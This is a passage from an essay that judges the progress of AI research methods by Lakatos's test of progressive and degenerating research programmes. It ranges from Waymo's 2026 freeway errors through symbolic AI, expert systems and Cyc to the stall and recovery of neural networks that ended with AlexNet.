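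In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which a highway patrol vehicle holds back the traffic behind it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November until the company showed that it had taken effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. Both the ban and the suspension were still in force on 18 November.

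Waymo said these errors caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in the injury statistics. The state was concerned about the workers and equipment inside the closures.

Construction zones have troubled self-driving cars for decades, but the mistakes have changed. Dickmanns's black-and-white cameras could not distinguish the yellow lines at German road works from the usual white ones, a problem that a colour camera is enough to solve. Twenty years later, the Delphi car still needed help in a construction zone. The Waymo cars had to recognise that a familiar road was temporarily off limits, and a repair in July 2026 did not prevent a recurrence in November. Maps, which had helped so much with lane keeping, are of little use when a crew closes a road overnight.

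The recurrence is some evidence of a new kind of error, because Waymo had worked on these cases and the mistake came back. The evidence would be much stronger if anyone outside the company knew how many closures its cars had handled correctly. If the cars used to enter one closure in a hundred and now enter one in ten thousand (invented numbers again), the error would be disappearing quickly, but a large fleet would still produce an occasional embarrassing incident. City streets have road works too, and California left Waymo's city service alone, so closures seem more likely to be rare cases that the present method can learn.

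The traffic break is harder to classify. Passing a slow vehicle is usually sensible, but it is wrong here because the police officer inside has authority over traffic. Almost none of Waymo's 271 million miles can have involved a human order that conflicted with ordinary driving, so the good record is weak evidence of how the cars will behave when one does. More examples may teach them this manoeuvre, but officers also improvise, and a car that has learned only the usual signals may still fail when an officer does something new.

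### Whether service in selected cities is full success

Whether self-driving cars have succeeded depends on which level of the industry's standard automation scale is the goal. A Level 4 car does all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions, and Waymo has run a public service with such cars since 2020. A Level 5 car could do this under all conditions, and IIHS says none exists yet.

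Level 4 is a rather easy goal to meet, because the company chooses the conditions. If it may choose them after seeing what its cars can do, even driving on an empty Autobahn in 1987 could count as full success. A fairer goal is to carry paying passengers around several large cities more safely than human drivers would. Waymo has done this, which isn't trivial even on mapped streets, but its cars can't drive wherever and whenever a competent person can.

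The range of places where self-driving cars operate is still widening. Waymo served the public in one metropolitan area in 2020, four by the end of 2024 and 13 by November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). Only five of the 13 had freeway service before Waymo suspended it. Dickmanns had started with motorways because they were the easy part of driving, but he had a human driver on board to handle the computer's errors.

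## Lakatos's test: progressive and degenerating research programmes

Fitting curves and sorting errors both work best while a method stays the same, but few methods do. Engineers kept adding components to self-driving cars, for example, and people could disagree about whether each addition was progress or a patch. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, designed his test to distinguish the two.

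### Core, belt and novel facts

Lakatos set out the test in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). He judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of claims their supporters have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The protective belt is everything else supporters need to predict an observation, such as assumptions about the number and shape of the planets and how the atmosphere bends light. When a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt and leave the core alone.

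Supporters can save any theory by changing enough of the assumptions around it. Lakatos saw nothing wrong with this in itself, so he judged the changes by what they led to. Suppose a programme goes through versions T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each of which deals with some failure of the previous version and keeps that version's successes. The series is theoretically progressive if every new version predicts some fact that nobody expected. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it is both, and otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos required new predictions at every step but confirmed ones only occasionally, because a good programme can go through a long run of apparent refutations before a prediction is confirmed.

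A prediction is novel only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will also be white has made no progress in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts two of his favourite examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialised society. It took place in Russia, and they explained this only afterwards. Lakatos thought Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising fact.

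On Lakatos's view, unsolved problems are only weak evidence against a research programme. Newton first modelled a single planet as a point orbiting a fixed sun. He knew this was false, because his third law implies that the sun moves too. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, treated the bodies as solid balls instead of points, and accounted for their spin and their pull on each other. He could foresee most of these corrections from the start, so the failures of the early models were no evidence against the programme. For the same reason, a list of things a young AI method can't do is weak evidence against it, provided that its supporters have some idea of what to do next.

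Lakatos thought a degenerating programme should be discarded only when a rival explained the programme's past successes and went on to predict more.

### Carnap's urn

Lakatos also described one way that programmes that don't predict observations can degenerate. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. The attempt raised smaller problems, some of which Carnap solved, while others raised smaller problems still. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this activity made the programme look progressive to its supporters. But it had started from the question of how evidence supports science and ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. In the extreme case, people work on "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". But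 a change of problem is fine if the new problem is more interesting and important than the old one.

Symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by having computers manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, is a good candidate. In 1969 John McCarthy, a founder of AI, and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a program that uses logic to reason about actions needs information about what each action leaves unchanged. If a robot paints a box, its program can't infer that the box is still in the same place unless someone has supplied a rule to that effect. Writing such a rule for every action and every object is hopeless, so researchers invented logics in which things stay as they are unless there is a reason for them to change.

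In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these logics failed on a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. The logics allowed the conclusion that the gun had become unloaded during the wait and that Fred was still alive. After years of work, researchers found repairs that worked for a fairly wide range of cases.

McCarthy and Hayes had found a real difficulty, because any machine that acts in the world has to keep track of what has changed. But the Yale shooting problem, in which the logic allows the conclusion that a loaded gun unloads itself, is a problem only for people who have chosen to use nonmonotonic logic. When a programme solves a sub-problem, it is useful to ask whether anyone outside the programme ever had that problem.

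### When the programme builds machines

Lakatos took most of his examples from physics, which studies things like planets that existed before anyone had a theory about them. AI researchers build what they observe, so they can easily produce new facts. At MIT around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the first program to discuss and rearrange a set of toy blocks in response to typed English. But Winograd had chosen the blocks, the vocabulary and the kinds of command. If every working demonstration counts as a confirmed novel prediction, any research programme will count as progressive as long as its members can write working programs.

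For the test to be useful here, somebody also has to make the prediction before the demonstration, and the prediction has to be about something the builders can't simply arrange.

Each new system should also do what the earlier ones did, and more. Lakatos required this of theories, and Einstein's theory explains everything that Newton's successfully explained. But AI programmers of the 1960s and 1970s usually started from scratch. SHRDLU could not solve the General Problem Solver's puzzles, and neither program could play chess. A growing list of demonstrations by separate programs is therefore poor evidence that any one method is progressing.

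The additions should also be related to the core. Lakatos admitted that, by his definitions, people could make a theory look progressive by tacking on an unrelated claim that happened to be true, so he asked for a closer connection. Programmers can do something similar by adding a module, or a thousand rules, for each new task. *Lakatos Review* (1983), a set of reading notes from McCarthy's computer files at Stanford, reports that Lakatos considered patched-up series of small adjustments mostly worthless because no unifying idea lies behind them, although people may get a few new predictions out of them with some help from statistics.

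Faster hardware can improve a program without any new ideas. The improvement is evidence for the research programme only if its supporters predicted what the extra speed would achieve, as the chess programmers did.

### What counts as a novel prediction

With machines, "novel prediction" can mean at least three things, and the same programme can do well on one and badly on another.

It can mean a level of performance that somebody forecasts in advance. Simon forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 he said that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Such forecasts are easy to check if they have a date and a clear goal, and both of Simon's failed. However, a correct forecast may still provide little evidence about the core. Deep Blue searched far more positions than any human player could, so its victory hardly supported Simon's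 view that people and computers solve problems in the same way. And if a forecast only extends an existing trend, its success is just one more confirming instance.

It can also mean success on tasks that the builders did not design the system for. Lakatos came close to this when he accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's theory explained the shift, but he got no credit under the original definition because the fact was already known. Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as novel if no rival predicts it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it. Mercury's shift counts under this definition because Einstein had been working on other problems.

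This meaning is probably the most useful for judging early success, because it bears directly on whether the solved cases resemble the unsolved ones. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders have to find out what the builders had in mind and which examples they had already seen.

The meaning closest to Lakatos's own is a claim about how minds work. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wanted their programs to explain human thought as well as to solve problems. They used the term "physical symbol system" for a device, such as a brain or a computer, that manipulates symbols by formal rules. Their hypothesis, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote, was that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

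The claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence is very hard to test. Newell and Simon explained that any symbol system of sufficient size can be organised to be intelligent, so a program that fails may have been too small or badly organised. The claim that symbol systems are necessary is easier to refute. It means that anything intelligent will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, so an intelligent machine that was not one would disprove it, although people could then argue about what counts as a symbol.

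### Symbolic AI in three stages

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided the history of symbolic AI up to 1988 into three stages of about ten years each. They did not list the programme's predictions, but readers can reconstruct them from the account. The hard core was Newell and Simon's hypothesis, and the protective belt contained the particular ways of representing knowledge and searching for solutions.

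From 1955 to 1965 researchers looked for general methods. The General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks an available action that reduces the difference, and repeats. In 1958 Simon made the bold prediction that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Such programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, but nobody got one to work across anything like that range.

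From 1965 to 1975, researchers under Minsky and Papert at MIT turned to the knowledge a program needs. They built microworlds, small artificial domains where a program can be given all the relevant knowledge. SHRDLU's table of blocks was the best known. Thomas Evans's program solved analogy problems, David Waltz's analysed visual scenes, and Patrick Winston's learned concepts from examples. They planned to make the microworlds gradually more realistic and then combine them.

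The microworld plan resembles Newton's, since both use models that everyone knows are too simple. But Newton could use his laws to work out what was wrong with each model and what to put in the next one. Researchers had no comparable guide for getting from a table of blocks to an office or a restaurant, and their prediction that they could combine microworlds failed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue that no such guide could exist, because one can't study business or the theatre alone and then add it to other areas. People make sense of each against a shared background of ordinary human concerns, which the microworlds left out.

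From about 1975, researchers tried to supply the background as common-sense knowledge. Minsky proposed frames, data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, with default assumptions that the program can replace with details of the actual case. Roger Schank's scripts did something similar for familiar sequences of events, such as a meal in a restaurant. Minsky had once predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. Winograd lost faith in AI and began teaching the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus's main inspiration, to computer science students at Stanford.

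Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that symbolic AI looked more and more like "a perfect example" of a degenerating programme. Their evidence was mostly that the field had run into unexpected difficulties and that its leaders had become gloomier. Lakatos would not have considered this enough, since every programme has unsolved difficulties.

Their conclusion holds up fairly well if one checks the predictions instead. The forecasts of general ability failed in all three stages, and the programs seldom did anything useful outside the domain they were written for. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of the programme, had predicted in the 1960s that researchers would fail to break everyday life down into separate facts, so he had anticipated the trouble with common sense that later surprised them.

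The record on human thought was better. In 1979 the psychologist Gordon Bower and two colleagues had people read stories about routine events, such as a visit to the doctor. The readers later tended to "remember" steps that the stories had left out, as they would if they were using scripts. This was a success, but a modest one, because psychologists had known since the 1930s that people fill in stories from their expectations.

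In 1988 no rival was ready to replace symbolic AI. Neural networks were the obvious candidate, but they had trouble with step-by-step problem solving, which symbolic programs did best. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that the new approach might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". By Lakatos's test, then, symbolic AI in 1988 was degenerating as a route to general intelligence but had not yet been superseded.

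### Expert systems

In the 1980s, defenders of symbolic AI had a good answer to this: it had started to make money. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had argued that a program's power comes mainly from specific knowledge rather than clever general reasoning. This changed the protective belt and led to a new prediction, that programs with simple reasoning and plenty of specialist knowledge would perform as well as specialists.

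The prediction came true in several narrow fields. Stanford's MYCIN used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 blind test on meningitis cases, outside experts rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for specialists at Stanford's medical school. Digital Equipment Corporation used the program XCON to work out which components each computer order needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1985, someone who judged symbolic AI by how well its forecasts had done could reasonably have called it progressive.

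Performance was worse on unplanned tasks. In 1984 McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would by then have died of dehydration. MYCIN had no rule about this and no general knowledge it could use to work it out.

Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. By the late 1980s XCON had thousands of rules, and its owners expected to revise about half of them every year as the products changed. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many companies gave up their expert systems over the next few years. Rule-based programs remain common in areas such as insurance and tax, but hardly anyone now regards them as a step towards general intelligence.

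### Cyc

Douglas Lenat accepted the criticism that expert systems lacked common sense and set out to write it down. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and planned for it to take about ten years. His staff entered facts and rules in a formal language, including things so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as the fact that people who die stay dead.

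Lakatos would have approved of how Lenat's project began, with a risky prediction. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted three phases. People would first enter knowledge by hand. Once the program had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading, with people helping only when it got stuck. Eventually it would reach the limits of human knowledge and do its own research.

Cyc never moved to learning mainly by reading. Decades later, Lenat's company, Cycorp, was still adding knowledge largely by hand. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of facts and rules and had taken more than a thousand person-years. Minsky had once hoped that cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts might be enough. Cyc had roughly a hundred times as many but still lacked a child's common sense.

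Cyc did find some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers find suitable patients for medical studies. But when the date passed, the plan was still to add more facts, and no equally risky prediction replaced the failed one. Lakatos's test is meant to detect the sort of defence that Cyc's supporters could offer, which is that nobody knows how many facts common sense requires, so the next ten million might make the difference. Cycorp published few results on public tests, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the program was improving.

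### Search, logic solvers and proof checkers

Some results of symbolic AI have lasted very well. Lakatos thought one could also judge a programme by how much it stimulated mathematics, which is a reason to count these results. Newton's followers had to develop the calculus to get their results. Symbolic AI stimulated a good deal of work on algorithms, some of it by people who would not have called themselves AI researchers.

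One example is A*, a method for finding the shortest route, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968 while working on a mobile robot. The program gives each partial route n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program always extends the partial route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. For example, it can't select a route of length 10 when one of length 9 exists, because it would first extend an unfinished part of the shorter route, which would have a score of at most 9. Video games and route planners still use A* and its descendants.

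Logic solvers improved even more. These programs search for a way to assign true or false to each variable so that a set of statements is true. The basic procedure, from 1962, is to guess a value, follow its consequences and back up on reaching a contradiction. In the 1990s researchers added a step in which the solver works out which combination of choices caused the contradiction and records a rule against it, so that it never tries that combination again. Modern solvers can handle some industrial problems with millions of variables, and chip makers use them to check designs.

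In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle the open question of whether the whole numbers from 1 upwards can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

Symbolic programs have also proved theorems and checked human proofs. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s. Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, and a team led by Thomas Hales did the same in 2014 for Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. More recently, researchers have begun to combine symbolic programs with neural networks, long a rival approach. In DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024), a neural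 network proposes the steps of a proof and a symbolic proof checker checks whether they are valid.

Chip makers and mathematicians had these problems before AI researchers did, so none of this is like Carnap's urn. It isn't quite like the calculus either, because the calculus helped Newton's followers explain the motions of the planets, which was their original goal, while logic solvers have done little to give computers common sense.

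Whether symbolic AI is progressive or degenerating therefore depends on which claim one treats as its core. If the claim is that explicit rules are enough for general intelligence, the programme was degenerating by the 1980s, and Cyc did not change that. If the claim is that computers can reason reliably about anything people can state exactly, the programme has kept producing new results for sixty years.

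### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend attacked the test in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited. He argued that a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so Lakatos's standards are a "verbal ornament" unless they come with a time limit. But he thought any limit would be arbitrary, and asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

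Lakatos himself had supplied some of the arguments for this criticism. He pointed out that the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, had lagged behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. He also wanted to shelter new programmes from established rivals for a while. Neural networks later became a famous example of a programme that recovered.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more embarrassing case. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported massive IQ gains between generations. Heredity could not explain these, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones.

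Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit how it is doing, including its failed predictions and lack of new ones. Feyerabend thought this conceded everything, and compared it to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. According to the encyclopedia, Lakatos's surviving letters contain no developed answer to this, and the problem is still open.

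The reply seems good enough for someone who only wants to forecast whether a programme will succeed. A forecaster doesn't need to forbid anything, and can lower the probability of success gradually instead of setting a deadline. Suppose that programmes that will eventually succeed have a 50% chance of a confirmed novel prediction in any five-year period, and that those that will fail have a 20% chance. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes independent periods.) If the probability of success starts at 20%, it falls to about 14% after one period without such a prediction, 9% after two and 6% after three. A confirmed prediction in the next period raises it to about 13%.

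So one can always wait a little longer, but at worse odds. This is why the open record matters. If supporters report only their successes, nobody can count the periods without any, which was part of the difficulty with Cyc. How bad the odds must get before a funding agency stops paying is a separate question that depends partly on the cost and on what else the agency could fund.

### Stagnant programmes

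A programme may also produce no confirmed predictions because nobody is yet able to test it. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for this, between progressive and degenerating. A programme is stagnant if it meets four criteria:

1. It has gone without empirical progress for so long that its own researchers see a crisis.
2. No rival programme is doing better.
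3. The obstacle is external, such as a lack of money or of suitable instruments, and does not come from wrong predictions, faulty methods or a badly posed problem.
4. The questions are too important to abandon.

Branahl sets no general time limit because fields differ so much, but suggests that the working life of a generation of researchers may be a reasonable guide in some fields. The main examples come from fundamental physics, where some theories predict particles at energies of around 10^15 gigaelectronvolts. The largest existing collider reaches about 10^4, and its planned successor might reach 10^5 in about forty years. One of these theories could therefore be correct and still go untested for centuries.

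The third criterion is meant to exclude cases like Johannes Kepler's attempt to explain the planets' distances from the sun by fitting regular solids inside one another. Kepler could have gone on indefinitely without finding an explanation of this kind, because the distances are accidents of how the solar system formed.

Around 1980 symbolic AI met three of the criteria. Researchers knew that they were stuck on common sense, the question was important, and there was no active rival. The lack of a rival counts somewhat less in the programme's favour because Minsky and Papert's book had helped to drive away funding for neural networks. The two sides disagreed about the third criterion, whether the obstacle was external. Lenat thought it was, because the difficulty lay in the amount of labour needed to enter the facts. Dreyfus thought there was no theory of everyday life to find, so the search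 for one was like Kepler's attempt to explain the spacing of the planets with regular solids.

The category is therefore hard to use during a dispute, because one first has to know why the programme is stuck. The best way to find out is to remove the supposed obstacle, which physicists can't yet do. Lenat did this for common sense, at least up to tens of millions of facts, and the programme remained stuck. Neural networks lacked computing power and data, and the research advanced once researchers had enough of both.

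## Neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s: a stalled programme that later succeeded

Neural networks are the hardest case for all three tests. For about fifteen years from the mid-1990s there was respectable evidence that they had stalled, then within about three years they overtook every rival at recognising speech and pictures. The method is a network with several layers of adjustable weights, trained by backpropagation. The goal is to recognise handwriting, speech and objects in photographs about as well as people do. Networks first beat people on the standard object-recognition test in 2015, according to *Synergizing Deep Learning and Full-Waveform Inversion* (2025).

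Research on networks had already collapsed once, after Minsky and Papert published their theorems about single-layer perceptrons in 1969. Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that Frank Rosenblatt's funding ran out, and that James Anderson, one of the few who carried on, had to live off other researchers' grants. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers between input and output. Rumelhart and McClelland's book on the subject sold 6,000 copies on the day it came out. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the revival in 1988 but thought it might only be "a deserved chance to fail", because networks might soon run into the same trouble with common sense as symbolic AI.

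### Why deep networks would not learn

Backpropagation starts at a network's output and works back one layer at a time, calculating each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the error in the output changes as that weight changes. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient barely changes.

Each step back multiplies the gradient by another factor. In a chain with one unit per layer, the gradient q steps back from the output is:

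g(q) = g(0) × (f′₁·w₁) × (f′₂·w₂) × … × (f′_q·w_q)

Here g(0) is the gradient at the output, each w is the weight between two neighbouring units, and each f′ is the slope of a unit's response to its input. The standard unit of the 1980s had an S-shaped response whose slope was never more than 0.25. If every weight is 1, the gradient ten steps back is at most 0.25^10, or about a millionth, of the gradient at the output. With a gradient that small, a change that takes an hour in the last layer would take about 120 years in the layer ten steps back.

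Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* explains why the obvious remedies fail. Larger weights push the units onto the flat parts of their curves, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate speeds up every layer equally, so the early layers stay just as far behind. Factors above 1 cause the opposite problem. Fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million, which makes the weights jump about wildly.

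The problem is worst in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their state back in at each step. Learning from something a hundred steps ago means multiplying the error by a hundred factors. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* (1995) traces the difficulty to the same long product, with matrices in place of single numbers.

Hochreiter reports a simple experiment in which a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence and repeat it at the end. With a gap of four steps, a conventional training method succeeded in up to 78% of trials. With a gap of ten steps, it never succeeded, even after five million training sequences. This looks very much like a new kind of error, because more training did not remove it and it depended on the length of the gap, which had been short in all the solved cases.

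Results like these led people to the broader conclusion that nobody could train very deep networks from scratch by backpropagation. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022) recounts that researchers widely believed this.

### The rivalry with support vector machines

Neural networks also gained a strong competitor, the support vector machine, whose invention Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates to 1991. Isabelle Guyon, one of its inventors, worked at Bell Laboratories in the same group as Yann LeCun, who was building networks to read handwriting.

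A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. The boundary can be curved, because the program in effect moves the examples into a space with many more dimensions and draws a flat boundary there. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that overlap. Training has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, while a neural network may end up with different weights each time it is trained. Vapnik's theory also gave mathematical limits on the expected error on new examples.

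Networks had nothing comparable. In 1995 LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared both methods in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. One of their networks had about 123,000 weights, about twice the number of training images. By the usual reasoning, it should have memorised those images and done badly on new ones. It did fairly well, which they called "somewhat of a mystery".

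| Method | Test error | Training time on a 1995 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 days |
| LeNet 1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | 3 days |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days |
| LeNet 4, a larger one | 1.1% | 14 days |
| LeNet 5, larger still | 0.9% | 20 days |
| Three LeNet 4 networks combined | 0.7% | 35 days |

The LeNets were convolutional networks, which detect the same small features, such as edges and corners, everywhere in an image, so their design built in some knowledge about pictures. LeNet 5 and the combined networks had also trained on extra images, made by slanting and stretching the originals. The support vector machine had neither advantage, and scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed its results. LeCun and his colleagues found its accuracy "most remarkable" for this reason. It was slower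 in use, though, taking about two seconds to read a digit against 0.04 seconds for LeNet 5, partly because it had to keep some 25,000 training images in memory.

By 1998 an improved support vector machine had reached an error rate of 0.8% on the MNIST handwritten digits, the same as the neural network LeNet 5 when distorted images were added to its training set. By 2002 another support vector machine had reached 0.6%. So someone choosing a method around 2000 could get the same accuracy from either, but only support vector machines had a satisfactory theory.

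*Support Vector Machines*, a pseudonymous essay by darktonystark, says that Vapnik bet in 1995, with LeCun as the witness, that nobody would be using neural networks by 2005. He lost, but many researchers shared his doubts. Geoffrey Hinton, one of Rumelhart's collaborators on backpropagation, says in his 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* that most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on it by the late 1990s. Psychologists still used it to model the mind, and companies used it to detect credit card fraud.

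The best documented sign of this neglect comes from NIPS, then the main conference on neural information processing. In 2000 its organisers pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and those with "support vector machines" were more likely. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recalled this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). Reviewers may have been prejudiced, or the better researchers may have moved on, and the correlation alone can't show which. Funding was also scarce. A Canadian research institute that agreed in 2004 to fund a small programme led by Hinton was one of the few sources of support for this work anywhere.

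The evidence fits a slump from about 1997 to 2010 better than the longer neglect some accounts describe. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) says the mainstream ignored neural networks for nearly 30 years, from the 1980s to the 2010s. But Simard and colleagues, who worked in the field at the time, describe networks as extremely popular in the early 1990s and out of favour only in the five years before they wrote.

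### What worked during the slump

Some networks did very well in those years. LeCun's group turned its digit reader into a system for reading whole cheques, which is much harder because the computer must find the amount and decide where one digit ends and the next begins. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio) describes training the character recogniser together with the parts that interpret the whole document, so that each learned to make up for the other's mistakes. Banks bought the system. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports that it was soon reading several million cheques a day.

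At IBM, Gerald Tesauro had a neural network learn backgammon by playing against itself. In 1992, after 300,000 practice games, his program TD-Gammon lost to a group of top players by only 13 points over 51 games. A later version, with 1.5 million practice games and a deeper search, lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games. Human experts changed how they played some opening positions after studying the program's choices. This was a clear and surprising success, but the same approach did much worse at chess and Go. One common explanation was that the dice in backgammon force a program to explore many different positions, so it was unclear how far the success would carry over to other problems.

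The third success dealt with the vanishing gradient itself. Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published long short-term memory, or LSTM, in 1997. An LSTM network has memory units that multiply the error by exactly 1 at each step, so it can travel back through any number of steps without shrinking. Other units act as gates, which learn when to store something and when to protect it from later inputs. On the task of remembering the first symbol, LSTM succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps, after training on about 5,000 sequences. On a harder version, it handled a gap of 1,000 steps with only about 60% more training than it needed for a gap of 50.

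LSTM deserved more attention than it got, but its tests were artificial puzzles, and a sceptic in 1997 could reasonably have asked whether any practical problem needed it. It took about ten years and faster computers for LSTM networks to start winning contests in reading connected handwriting.

### The recovery from 2006 to 2012

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues found a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time and without labels. Each layer learned to model the patterns in the output of the layer below. A further round of training, without backpropagation, then adjusted all the layers together. In another paper that year, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used backpropagation for this last step. Training layer by layer first gave the early layers sensible starting weights, so they depended less on the weak signal that reached them from the output. On MNIST, the network in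 the first paper had an error rate of 1.25% without any built-in knowledge about pictures, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine that also had none.

That was a small improvement on an old test, but it changed what people thought was possible. Schmidhuber had done something similar with recurrent networks in 1991, as his own history, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), points out. Computers at the time were probably too slow to make it very useful.

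Faster hardware came from graphics processors (GPUs), which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software made it fairly easy to program them for other purposes. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes how Rajat Raina and colleagues used GPUs in 2009 to train a network with 100 million weights up to 70 times faster than on ordinary processors.

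The most revealing experiment of the period tried to do without new ideas. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether deep networks trained by ordinary backpropagation really did not work or "just need more training time". They used no pretraining and no convolution. They made the networks large, distorted the training images afresh on every pass so that the same image rarely appeared twice, and ran everything on a graphics card.

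| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.9 | 0.44% | 108 hours |

The 0.35% error was a new record, slightly better than the 0.39% and 0.40% of earlier, more complicated networks. The card was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months to train the best network. Even the network with nine hidden layers learned, although it did no better than much smaller ones.

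The next advance came in speech recognition, where most systems since the 1980s had used statistical models of sound that improved slowly. In 2009 Hinton's students Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl replaced the part that identifies individual speech sounds with a deep network, and soon had record results on a small standard test. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft did the same for telephone conversations and cut the share of words their system got wrong from 27.4% to 18.5%. This was the first large practical gain to convince people outside the small group of enthusiasts. By the end of 2012 Google was using a deep network for voice search on its phones.

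For photographs, researchers first needed enough examples. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues built ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, by paying people over the internet to sort them. An annual contest began in 2010, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could guess five categories for each picture and was marked wrong only if none of them was correct. The winners' error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011.

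In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million weights, in the ImageNet contest. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (*Synergizing Deep Learning and Full-Waveform Inversion* gives 16.4%, the result without extra training images from outside the contest.) AlexNet was the only neural network entered that year, according to the same paper, and in later years neural networks came to dominate the contest. Its design clearly descended from the LeNets, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for games.

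### Hardware, ideas or neglect

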